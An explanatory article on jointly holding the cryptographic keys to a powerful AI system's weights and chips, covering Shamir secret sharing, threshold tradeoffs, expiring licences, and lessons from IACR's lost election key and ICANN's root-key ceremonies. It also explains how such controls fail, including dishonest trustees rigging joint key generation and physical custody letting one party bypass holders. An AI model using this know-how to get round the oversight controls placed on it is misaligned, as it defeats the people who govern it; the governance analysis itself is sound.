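# Lost, withheld and coerced keys in multi-state control of AI

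## What does it mean for several states to hold the keys to one AI system?

Multi-state key control is a proposed way for several countries to own a powerful AI system jointly, so that none of them can run it alone. The members encrypt the system, or build a cryptographic check into the chips it runs on, and divide the key among themselves. The system then works only when enough members apply their parts of the key. Bank vaults that need two keys and the coded locks on some nuclear weapons work on the same principle. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several versions for AI, some to stop reckless training runs and others to keep a single government from controlling the technology alone. These arrangements can fail because keys may go missing, governments may refuse to use them, or someone may coerce a key holder.

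### Weights, keys and shares

The keys lock the file that stores a trained AI model's *weights*. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted until the model performs well, and the model consists mainly of them. Anyone who can read the weights and has suitable chips can run or alter the model. Altering it can be cheap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who used $200 and a single graphics processor to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public.

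Encryption scrambles the file into what looks like random noise, and a key, which is a long number, unscrambles it. The key is only a few dozen characters long, while the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. So the members can keep the scrambled file wherever is convenient and concentrate on the key.

Adi Shamir's 1979 method lets the states divide a key into pieces, called *shares*, so that no single share reveals anything about the key and losing one need not destroy it. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes the method as hiding the secret as the constant term of a randomly generated polynomial. If the states simply cut the key into pieces, each piece would reveal some of the digits, and losing any piece would make the whole key unusable.

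The smallest useful case has three members, any two of whom can together recover the secret. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Member A receives the line's height at x = 1 (10), B the height at x = 2 (13), and C the height at x = 3 (16). Nobody receives the height at x = 0, which is the secret. A and C together can calculate that the line rises 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so the height one step back from A's point is 7. B alone cannot work out the secret, because a line of any slope can pass through a single point.

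With ordinary whole numbers, B would still learn a little, because if the slope is a whole number, a height of 13 at x = 2 means the secret must be odd. Real schemes prevent this by counting round a circle of prime size, as on a clock with eleven hours (in practice a vastly larger number). On that clock, B's share becomes 2, and every secret from 0 to 10 fits it equally well. The formal definition in *NOMAI* (2026), a paper on machine learning with private weights, has the same parts: a finite field of numbers, a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret, and one public point for each party.

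Higher thresholds need curvier lines. Two points fix a straight line and three fix a parabola. For a threshold of six out of nine, the dealer chooses a curve with six coefficients, one of them the secret and the other five random, and hands out nine points on it. Any six points recover the secret, while five reveal nothing whatever about it. A threshold of "t of n" therefore means that any t of the n shares are enough. (Some technical papers use the letter differently: in *Giskard* (2026), on decentralised learning, t shares reveal nothing and t + 1 recover the secret.)

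Somebody has to choose the curve, and a careless or dishonest dealer could give one member a bad point, which that member might discover only in a crisis. *Giskard* uses a *verifiable* form of secret sharing, in which honest parties can reject inconsistent shares or reconstruct the secret despite malformed ones. Another problem arises when members combine their shares. If they send them to one computer that rebuilds the key, whoever runs that computer can keep the whole key. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each member use its share to produce a partial decryption. The partial results combine into the readable file without the key ever existing in one place, although the file itself still sits on somebody's machines.

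### What a key can lock

Stored weights are the simplest case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures together with a security processor. Weights could leave the device only in encrypted form, possibly readable only by specific other devices. But a thief has to succeed only once, because the members cannot recall a copied file by voting. In a companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

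A lock on training uses signatures, because before training there are no finished weights to decrypt. Each member has a private signing key, and the chips start a job only if it carries the required signatures. If a member loses its signing key, the others can replace it as long as they can still update the chips to accept a new one. But if too many members lose their shares of a decryption key, the weights are permanently unreadable unless somebody kept another copy.

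Deployment, meaning the release of a finished model for use, can have its own signature lock. The lock on the weights can also block deployment, since nobody can run a model without readable weights, but it is a crude substitute. Members who unlock a model for a week of safety tests also give the operator everything it needs to deploy that model.

The power to change the rules on the chips overrides the other powers. Under the 2025 hardware proposal, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set and update those rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss both consensus among approvers and supermajorities. No other approval threshold can be effectively higher than the threshold for changing the rules. If six of nine members must sign a training run but five can rewrite the chips' software, those five can remove the six-signature requirement and approve the run themselves.

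There may also be more key holders than states. In the licensing scheme of *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), the chip's built-in software contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects that software from modification. The manufacturer could presumably sign a version containing another regulator's key, so a treaty that counted only governments as key holders would omit the manufacturer.

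### When a refusal takes effect

If six members unlock the weights on Monday and one changes its mind on Tuesday, withdrawing its consent has no immediate effect. The readable weights are already in the chips' memory, and the model can run without using the key again. The member's consent matters again when the machines restart from the encrypted copy, when the operator moves the model to another site, or when the chips run some other scheduled check. If the operator kept a readable copy on disk, it might never need the member's consent again.

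For this reason, several designs add permissions that run out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which keys act as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computation. After that, the chip shuts down or works at reduced capacity until its operator obtains a new licence. In the 2024 scheme, the chip records the work it has done and stops once it has used up its allowance. Each licence must carry a higher number than any before it, so the operator cannot reuse an old one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide scheme to halt training above a set amount of computation.

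The size of the allowance determines how soon a member's refusal takes effect. If an allowance lasts thirty days at full load, a member that turns against the project at the end of day two must wait twenty-eight days. If the operator drops to half speed, the wait becomes fifty-six days, because the chip measures the allowance in work done rather than days. Smaller allowances shorten the wait, but members must assemble their keys more often, and each time a mislaid share could stop a system that all of them want to keep running.

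### The proposals

Sastry and colleagues set out the idea in 2024 as a way to prevent risky training runs. They imagine spreading control of a "start switch" among several parties, or giving it to a third party, with digital votes and vetoes over how large amounts of computing power are used. Under a multisignature protocol, modified chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it. Read literally, this sets the threshold at all n parties, so any one of them can stop a run. For a domestic version, they suggest that regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the control rights.

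Their precedent is the *permissive action link*, a security system on nuclear weapons that requires several authorised people to unlock the weapon for possible use. It shows that a government can accept a coded lock on something it may need in a hurry. It is a weaker model for a joint AI project, because the officers who unlock a weapon serve one government, which can replace an officer who falls ill or disobeys, while sovereign states have no common superior. A weapon also stays locked until the day of use, whereas an AI service runs continuously, so its operators already have access most of the time.

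Sastry and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to a shared switch. It makes it harder for one actor to take a reckless step alone, but it also gives great power to everyone with a veto. Sastry and colleagues cite cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked desirable progress. Voters also need to know what they are voting on, and the details of a training run may be commercially sensitive. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, since they can prove a claim about the run without disclosing the data behind it. Sastry and colleagues call the whole scheme speculative, perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and say this kind of enforcement has not been proven feasible.

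Another approach, *shared model governance*, divides control of the model itself, so that the parties can train or use it only while they all agree. They might each hold a different portion of the weights. Or they might split every weight into shares and calculate jointly by *secure multi-party computation*, a family of methods in which each party contributes a private input and learns only its own output. No complete, readable copy of the weights need ever exist, so a member who withdraws can stop the next calculation. The drawback is that joint calculation is slower. The definitions in *NOMAI* imply that parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but after multiplying two of them they need an extra step to reduce the polynomial that encodes the shares to its proper degree. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplications. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that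 can prove which program they are running, would be faster, but the parties would have to trust the hardware.

The fullest political sketch is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a research note that serves as the running example from here on. The note defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model weights, "if technically feasible", and distribute parts to each founding member. Decryption would require the agreement of two-thirds of them, which is six of nine. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's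 method in a footnote. The arrangement is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. The note does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. It describes the United States as unlikely to accept this arrangement and offers a milder variant. In that variant, each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it believes that others are breaking the agreement.

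The note's voting rules give the United States a veto that its share of the keys does not. Major decisions, including deployment, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Votes are allocated by investment, so the United States has 52 per cent and can block any major decision by itself. It cannot block a decryption by itself, because decryption takes six shares and the other eight founders have eight between them. Six governments could therefore decrypt the weights for a use that the project had lawfully voted down, although half of the data centres would be on American soil.

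The author describes the note as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and has since grown more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all. The note contains no rule for a lost share. Its draft treaty covers votes, equity and membership, but mentions neither the divided key nor the kill switches. The six-of-nine lock is a useful example because it is concrete, and any real agreement would have to fill the same gaps.

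### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. The conflict between these demands is called the *always/never problem*, and a jointly owned AI system has it too. Requiring more shares to start the system makes an improper start less likely, but it also makes a proper start easier to disrupt. The balance may need to shift over time, because a laboratory model can wait a month for a missing signature but a model that hospitals or power grids depend on could not.

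A key is lost when its holder would use it but cannot. For example, a fire may destroy the device that stores the share, the only two people who know the passcode may die in the same accident, or the share may turn out to have been faulty since the dealer issued it. When shares are counted, a lost share has the same effect as a vote against, even if its holder wants the system to run.

Refusal, or withheld consent, means deliberately not using a working key. The lock would be pointless if members couldn't refuse, and in the Forethought design the other founders' ability to do so is the check on the United States. A government can refuse because it has seen alarming test results or because it wants a concession on tariffs. In either case, the cryptographic system can detect only that the government's share of the key did not arrive.

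An adversary may coerce a state into using its key or withholding it, either by threatening the state with sanctions or force or by targeting the one official who carries the device. A coerced share is mathematically identical to one given freely, so the threshold is the only defence that the cryptography itself provides. In the running example, an adversary must coerce six members to open the weights against the will of all nine, but only four to keep the weights shut.

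## How many missing keys can the system survive?

If t of the n members are needed to open the weights, the system survives up to n − t missing keys. One more stops it, so the smallest blocking group has n − t + 1 members. Misuse, meaning opening the weights without proper authority, takes t shares. At every threshold, the shares needed for misuse and the members needed to block add up to t + (n − t + 1) = n + 1. In the running example, six of the nine members are needed to open the weights and four to keep them shut, which makes ten.

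With nine states, the number of shares needed for misuse and the number of missing shares that causes a lockout therefore always add up to ten. If the states raise the threshold from six to seven, a thief needs a seventh share, but three absent members can lock out the rest, rather than four. If all nine shares are required, losing one in a fire locks everyone out. Only a larger membership raises both numbers. With eleven members and a threshold of seven, misuse takes seven shares and blocking takes five members, but each added member is another government to bring into the treaty.

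*Paralysis Proofs*, a paper on cryptocurrency custody by Zhang, Daian and colleagues, calls this problem a "shareholders' dilemma". Partners who want equal ownership are drawn to a rule that requires every key share. This rule gives the best protection against theft and collusion, but a single lost share freezes the asset permanently. States have the same reason to want a veto each. The paper's remedy is to lower the number of shares required, but only once a member can be proved unavailable.

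### Nine members at five per cent

To put numbers on the tradeoff, assume that at any given attempt each member has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to supply its share, and that one member's absence has no bearing on another's. The number of absent members then follows the binomial distribution. The probability that exactly k of n members are absent is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

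where p is 0.05 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. A lockout happens when k reaches n − t + 1, so its probability is the sum of P(k) from k = n − t + 1 up to n.

Under nine of nine, all members are present with probability 0.95^9, or 63 per cent, so the attempt fails 37 per cent of the time. Under six of nine, it fails if four or more members are absent. There are 126 ways to choose four members from nine, so the probability of exactly four absences is 126 × 0.05^4 × 0.95^5, or 0.061 per cent. Five or more absences add another 0.003 per cent, for a total of 0.064 per cent. Under five of nine, the attempt fails only if five or more members are absent, which has a probability of 0.003 per cent.

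The same formula gives the risk of theft if p is the chance that an adversary obtains any given share and P(k) is summed from t to n. The table also uses 5 per cent for theft, to make the columns comparable.

| Threshold | Missing keys it survives | Chance of lockout | Chance that enough shares are stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 0.003% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 0.064% | 1 in 870,000 |
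| 7 of 9 | 2 | 0.84% | 1 in 39 million |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 7.1% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 37% | 1 in 512 billion |

If one holder had the only key, it would be unavailable 5 per cent of the time, so the nine-of-nine rule is seven times as likely to fail. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira make the same point in *REACTIVE* about elections, where several trustees often hold the keys that decrypt the count. They point out that a scheme that needs every key is more fragile than one that needs only one.

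The table also shows how much worse than a lockout (a failed attempt to open the weights) a treaty's drafters must consider misuse to justify a higher threshold. Moving from five of nine to six raises the chance of lockout by the probability of exactly four absences and lowers the chance of theft by the probability of exactly five stolen shares. The increase is 19 times the reduction, so six is better than five only if misuse is more than 19 times as bad as a lockout. For the step from six to seven, the ratio is 19 cubed, or 6,859. On these assumptions, Forethought's two-thirds rule is therefore the best choice for drafters who consider misuse between 19 and about 6,900 times as bad as a lockout.

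That range is wide, but it shifts considerably when the inputs change. If thieves have only a 1 per cent chance of getting each share, while the chance of absence stays at 5 per cent, misuse must be about 50,000 times as bad as a lockout before six is a better choice than five. Nobody has measured either rate for governments holding keys of this kind. Experience with cryptocurrency suggests that loss deserves at least as much attention as theft. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates from around 2019 that lost keys had made about 4 million bitcoin inaccessible, while thieves had taken more than 980,000 from exchanges. The theft figure excludes bitcoin stolen elsewhere, and many of the lost keys probably belonged to private individuals with few or no procedures for protecting them.

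### One attempt or many years

These percentages are for one attempt to assemble the keys. If the chips need a new licence every month, the members must assemble their keys twelve times a year. If absences are independent from month to month, the probability of at least one failure in the year is 99.6 per cent under a nine-of-nine rule and 0.77 per cent under a six-of-nine rule.

Lost shares are worse than temporary absences because the losses accumulate. Suppose each share has a 5 per cent chance of being permanently lost in any year and nobody replaces lost shares. If six of the nine shares are needed, the chance of lockout is 0.064 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after five. Benaloh and colleagues describe the same problem in a scheme that stores election keys on a group of secure devices. If the administrator removes failing devices and adds none, the number remaining eventually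 falls below the threshold and decryption becomes impossible.

Thefts accumulate too. An adversary that copies one share a year has six after six years. Members can prevent this by *refreshing* their shares, which changes every share but not the secret. In the earlier three-member example, the members can jointly add a random line that passes through zero, say y = 2x, which turns y = 7 + 3x into y = 7 + 5x. A's share changes from 10 to 12 and B's from 13 to 17. A thief who holds A's old share and B's new one would calculate a secret of 3 instead of 7. The refresh works only if members destroy the old shares, since any two old ones still give 7.

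### Keys that fail together

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that members' absences are independent. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a bloc of four members leaves together. Under six of nine, their departure alone causes a lockout, because only five members remain. The total chance of lockout is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00064, or about 1.1 per cent, which is more than 16 times the independent estimate. Better safes would hardly reduce it, because even if every member cut its own absence rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the total would fall only to 1.0 per cent.

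A five-of-nine rule does better, since the five who stay can still open the weights. But all five must then be present, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of being absent, at least one will be absent 23 per cent of the time. The overall chance of lockout is 0.23 per cent, which is about a fifth of the six-of-nine figure but some 70 times what the same rule would give if absences were independent.

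A designer can learn very little about the risk of lockout from each member's absence rate alone. If nine members are each absent 5 per cent of the time, the average number absent is 0.45. When six of the nine keys are needed, a lockout takes at least four absences, so lockouts can happen at most 0.45/4, or 11.25 per cent, of the time. They would happen that often if members were always absent in groups of exactly four, and never if no more than three were absent at once. Any lockout rate from zero to 11.25 per cent is consistent with the same 5 per cent absence rate, and a designer can narrow that range only by knowing what the members have in common.

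Five of Forethought's nine founders form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are just enough to block decryption. If a dispute split the founders along that line, neither side could decrypt the weights without at least one key from the other. A war in East Asia might cut off Japan and South Korea together. The remaining seven could then lose only one more key before being locked out, and the chance of lockout would rise to 4.4 per cent even if the war made no other founder less reliable.

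Shared equipment can also cause several members to lose access to their keys at the same time. Members might buy their key devices from one supplier, or a software update might disable every device of one model at once. Shared equipment raises the risk of theft just as much. If six members use the same model and there is a one in a thousand chance that an adversary finds a way to read shares from it, the risk of theft is at least one in a thousand, rather than the one in 870,000 shown in the table.

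Elections offer some evidence that key holders are less independent in practice than they appear. Benaloh and colleagues report that trustees typically all run identical software, often on devices that somebody else has given them. Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for Swiss government elections, has gone further than most by keeping its four keys on four machines with different operating systems, so that a flaw in one system does not expose them all. Yet the teams that operate the machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post. In Franklin County, Idaho, a 2022 election used a proper threshold scheme, with ordinary citizens as trustees. But the election administrator had custody of everything, because the trustees' devices and exported copies of the keys were kept in safes that the administrator controlled.

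A bug in shared software can also freeze an asset even when nobody has lost a key. Zhang and colleagues cite the Parity multisignature wallet, a program for holding cryptocurrency under several keys, where a bug froze $150 million.

The way members create the key can introduce a less obvious common weakness. To avoid relying on a dealer, they can generate the key jointly. Each member contributes a secret number and splits it into shares for the others, and the key is the sum of the contributions. The threshold protocols used in elections follow a design by Torben Pedersen. Benaloh and colleagues show that in the plain form of this design, two dishonest trustees out of three can cheat even when the rule requires all three. One of them waits to see the public part of the others' contributions, then chooses its own so that the total is a key it already knows, and the honest trustee sees nothing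 unusual.

This attack works whenever there are too few honest members to reconstruct the dishonest members' contributions. In a six-of-nine scheme, that means five honest members or fewer. Four dishonest governments, which should only be able to block use of the key, could therefore hold the complete key from the first day, although the treaty requires six. The sum of n + 1 thus holds only if the shares were created securely. In the known remedies, which are simple, members either commit to their contributions before revealing them or prove that they know the secrets behind them. Benaloh and colleagues prove that a related safeguard in Belenios, another voting system, protects against any group smaller than the threshold, given standard cryptographic assumptions.

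### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic body that runs the main cryptography conferences, cancelled an election in 2025 because a key was lost and its voting system followed the every-key rule. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, a browser-based system that encrypts the votes and can add them up without decrypting each ballot. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts.

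Two trustees uploaded their decryption shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the tally. In its statement of 21 November, IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that it had required all three shares to stop any two trustees from colluding to fix the outcome or read individual votes. IACR voided the election and started another the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll, to run until 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The association also promised a written procedure for trustees and a new threshold of two out of three. An unofficial copy of IACR's board page lists holders for all seven posts with terms starting in 2026, so the second count presumably succeeded.

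If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being lost, the old rule fails with probability 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3 per cent. The new rule fails only if at least two keys are missing, which has probability 3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3, or 0.7 per cent, about a twentieth of the old figure.

The change lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader of Schneier's security blog post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) asked how the association could adopt the change if that had been the aim. The heise online news report *WTF* described the change as a slight weakening of security. But if each trustee has the same 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the weakening is more than slight, because the chance that enough trustees are corrupt to conspire rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 138. Neither figure is a forecast, since real conspirators recruit each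 other.

Another of Schneier's readers suggested requiring three of five keys. A conspiracy would need three people, as under the original rule, but the chance of lockout would be lower, at 0.12 per cent if each key has a 5 per cent chance of being missing. The members would have to find two more people they trust and make sure that the keyholders don't all keep their keys in the same way.

The association may not have been free to choose a two-of-three scheme at the start. Speakers on Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode about the failure, said that Helios had no built-in option for one, although other voting systems did. Benaloh and colleagues describe a workaround that needs no new software. Three trustees sit at a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys,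 but the extra copies bring risks of their own.

IACR could ask its members to vote again, so the mistake delayed it by about a month. But if four of the nine founders of a jointly owned AI system lose their shares of a decryption key and no other copy of the weights exists, the members have to train the model again. Choosing experts to hold the keys offers little reassurance, because the IACR trustees were professional cryptographers and had only three keys to look after.

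### Refusals are not accidents

All these calculations assume that shares go missing through accidents such as fires, which are unrelated to the decision being made. But a government that withholds its share does so because of the decision. Nine governments might all approve a hundred routine licences, and then five might refuse on the day a safety test goes badly. The refusal rate over the first hundred decisions would not help predict the next one.

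The threshold also affects how often governments refuse. If all nine keys are required, any government can hold up the project alone and ask for something in return. If six of nine are enough, a government that wants to block the project has to find three partners, so successful blocks will tend to come from organised groups. The binomial formula doesn't account for this coordination because it treats refusals as independent.

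A designer also should not aim only to make refusals rare. If refusals counted as breakdowns, the best rule in the calculation would be one of nine, which fails only when all nine members are missing. That rule would let any member run the system alone.

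## Who should hold a spare key, and what does a spare cost?

A government can reverse a decision to withhold its share, but not the loss of it. If four of Forethought's nine founders lose their shares, the members will still have the encrypted weights and can copy them, but nobody will ever be able to decrypt them and run the model again. A pause, by contrast, leaves the weights intact, and the members can resume work as soon as six of them agree.

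If the system is running when the members discover the loss, they may still be able to save the weights. The chips' memory holds the weights in readable form, so the operator could encrypt them under a new key before anyone switches the machines off. But the operator would need a way to copy the weights out of the chips, which the lock exists to prevent.

Loss can also be deliberate. Four founders could permanently end the project by destroying their own shares, even if the other five objected. Some members might want that power as a last resort against a dangerous model. Spare shares would remove that power, so the members have to decide, before choosing a backup, whether a group that can block the system should also be able to destroy it.

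### Keeping spares at home

The simplest backup is a second copy. The state writes its share to another device, seals the device in a numbered bag that shows whether anyone has opened it, and stores it in a different city. Suppose each site independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy and a 5 per cent chance that a thief reads it. Adding the second copy cuts the chance that the state loses its share entirely from 5 to 0.25 per cent (0.05²), but raises the chance of theft from 5 to 9.75 per cent, because a thief needs to read only one of the copies.

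Nested sharing reduces both risks. The state treats its share as a secret in its own right and applies Shamir's method to it again. In the earlier three-member example, member A's share was 10. A can draw a new line, y = 10 + 4x, and give its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 (14, 18 and 22) to three domestic custodians, perhaps the defence ministry, the central bank and the supreme court. Any two of them can rebuild the 10. The state loses its share only if at least two custodians lose their pieces, which has a probability of

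3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725 per cent.

A thief also needs two pieces, so the chance of theft is also 0.725 per cent. If all nine founders split their keys this way, the chance of a lockout under the six-of-nine rule would fall from 0.064 per cent to about 1 in 3 million.

No real arrangement would be that safe, because custodians in one country have a lot in common. If a single event, such as a fault in a device all the custodians use, has a 1 per cent chance of destroying every piece in a state, that state's risk of loss rises from 0.7 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

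Nesting does not protect against refusal, because the three custodians take their orders from the same government. Suppose the government also refuses 5 per cent of the time, independently of any loss. Its share then fails to arrive 9.75 per cent of the time without nesting and 5.7 per cent of the time with it. Refusals account for nearly all of the 5.7 per cent.

A state can divide its share in this way without asking anyone, because the number it supplies to the others is unchanged. For the same reason, the other eight can't tell whether it has divided its share. A treaty that relies on nesting would need inspections, or at least a regular test in which each state uses its share on a dummy file.

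### Repairing a share

The other members can also rebuild a lost share without revealing the whole key. Laing and Stinson are among the cryptographers who have worked on such *repairable threshold schemes*. The three-member example is enough to show one way of doing it. Suppose C has lost its share, 16, while A still has 10 and B has 13. The three heights lie on a straight line, so C's height is twice B's minus A's, or 26 − 10. If A and B simply sent C those two numbers, C could work out both their shares and then the secret. They disguise the numbers first:

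1. A splits −10 into two random parts, say 4 and −14, and sends the −14 to B.
2. B splits 26 into two random parts, say 9 and 17, and sends the 9 to A.
3. A adds the parts it now holds (4 + 9) and sends C the total, 13. B does the same (−14 + 17) and sends C a 3.
4. C adds 13 and 3 and has its 16 back.

C has learned only the number it used to have. A and B have each seen one random part of the other's number, from which they learn nothing if the scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime, as real schemes do.

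Under a six-of-nine rule, six members with working shares must take part in a repair, so the members have to replace lost shares before a fourth is lost. Without replacements, the chance of lockout in the earlier calculation reached 12 per cent after five years. If the members check all nine shares every year and repair the missing ones, the chance over the same period is about 0.3 per cent, with no extra copies stored in a vault.

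The same calculation can produce any point on the curve. Six members could use it to make a share for a newly admitted tenth state, or to calculate the height at zero, which is the key itself. Six members can open the weights anyway, so this gives them no new power if they all know which point they are calculating. But a member who believes it is helping Canada to recover a share could actually be helping to create a new one. Each member's own software should check which point the group is calculating.

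Repairing a lost share is not enough after a theft. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), written for a key that protects the internet's directory, lists equipment theft as a possible cause of both loss and compromise of the key. A state whose device has been stolen can get its share back from the other members, but the thief still has a working copy. The members therefore also need to refresh all the shares so that the stolen one no longer works.

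### The internet's root key

This plan protects the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged entries. The chain of signatures begins with one key, the root key signing key (KSK). ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA team. Since 2010 it has relied on people in several countries to hold the means of recovering the key.

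The root key is kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it, at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites and make enough signatures for the next quarter. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a module works only with the credentials of three of that site's seven volunteers, called crypto officers.

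IANA also keeps encrypted copies of the root key in the safes at both sites. It has divided the key that decrypts them among seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, any five of whom can rebuild it. If every module failed, recovering the root key would require both a copy from IANA and the shares of five holders.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the seven current holders: two from the United States and one each from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago. Three have served since 2010. They are respected internet engineers rather than government delegates, and they apply by sending IANA a statement of interest. IANA excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. It mentions no quota by country, but with the present mix,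 the other five holders would be just enough if both Americans were unavailable.

According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each holder of a key share must prove every year that the card and its sealed bag are safe, and must travel to a ceremony about every five years so that staff can test or update the card. Holders should also be able to reach an emergency ceremony at 48 to 72 hours' notice. IANA lists twelve reserves who can take over when a holder steps down. The reserves have no cards until then, so they protect against losing a holder without giving a thief another card to steal. A multi-state AI project could copy this at little cost by having each government name and vet a deputy in advance.

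IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out what happens when a holder disappears. Staff try every known means of contact, including the emergency contact each holder should have named. If they get the card back, they inspect its bag. A card in an intact bag can go to a new holder, but staff should treat the card as compromised if there is too little evidence that nobody has tampered with it. If the holder can no longer reach the card, it counts as lost. IANA does not copy an individual share, but it can create a new recovery key and give all seven holders new shares, which requires all seven to attend.

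IANA can replace the root key because the key is used for signing. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff generate and publish a temporary root key if the old one is inaccessible and the recovery holders can't come. Even if the holders lost all seven cards, the internet would still have a signed directory. An AI project couldn't use a new key to open weights encrypted with the old one, so its spares have to be more reliable than IANA's.

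### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The root key system ran into trouble in two months of 2020, though nobody had lost a share either time. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that a mechanism protecting one of the safes had failed. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a delay and mentioned the replica site in Virginia as a fallback. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that a locksmith needed about 20 hours to drill out the lock, while IANA staff took shifts guarding the room. On 15 February, Kim Davies, who runs IANA, announced that the safe was open and the ceremony would begin at midnight UTC. The volunteers had spent three extra nights in hotels. It was the first delay in ten years, and it did no damage because the signatures already in use had not expired.

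The pandemic was more serious because it affected many of the volunteers at once. The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) reported that some volunteers had withdrawn and others could not get flights, so the IANA team had little confidence of reaching the usual quorum. Without new signatures, computers that check them would have started rejecting the directory in July. The volunteers lived far apart because ICANN wanted to make collusion harder, and the distance now made it difficult for them to meet.

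ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record four options, in order of preference. The first was to hold the ceremony as planned. The second was to use only volunteers based in the United States. The Virginia site had exactly three of them, so one illness would have stopped the ceremony. The third was to hold the ceremony with only staff and contractors from the Los Angeles area in the room. The last was to stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to turn off their checks, with a high risk of widespread outages.

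ICANN chose the Los Angeles ceremony. Four crypto officers posted the physical keys for their safe deposit boxes to four staff members, in tamper-evident bags, and watched online as staff used them. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people attended in person, and they planned to make nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year. On a mailing list for network operators, Sergey Myasoedov (2020) had objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN's board recognised that trust might suffer, and relied on an outside auditor and a live broadcast to limit the damage.

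The plan worked because the crypto officers' credentials never leave ICANN's buildings. Each officer takes home only the key to a deposit box, and IANA's disaster procedure allows staff to drill the box if the officer can't come or send the key. The cards inside add little protection because IANA's published policy includes their PIN. *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* (Foley, 2024) explains that IANA relies on physical rather than logical security for these credentials. The officers can refuse to attend and raise the alarm, but they can't reliably prevent ICANN from using the root key. If the founders of a joint AI project kept their devices in a safe at an American data centre, anyone who controlled the building for a day could likewise proceed without their consent.

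By 2026 ICANN had replaced both the modules and the root key. It learned in April 2023 that the manufacturer was discontinuing the modules, which could not export the key to another maker's devices. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) therefore proposed generating a new key on new equipment, while keeping the three-of-seven rule for use and the five-of-seven rule for recovery. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) records that in April 2024 staff replaced two of the recovery holders and reissued the recovery credentials. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

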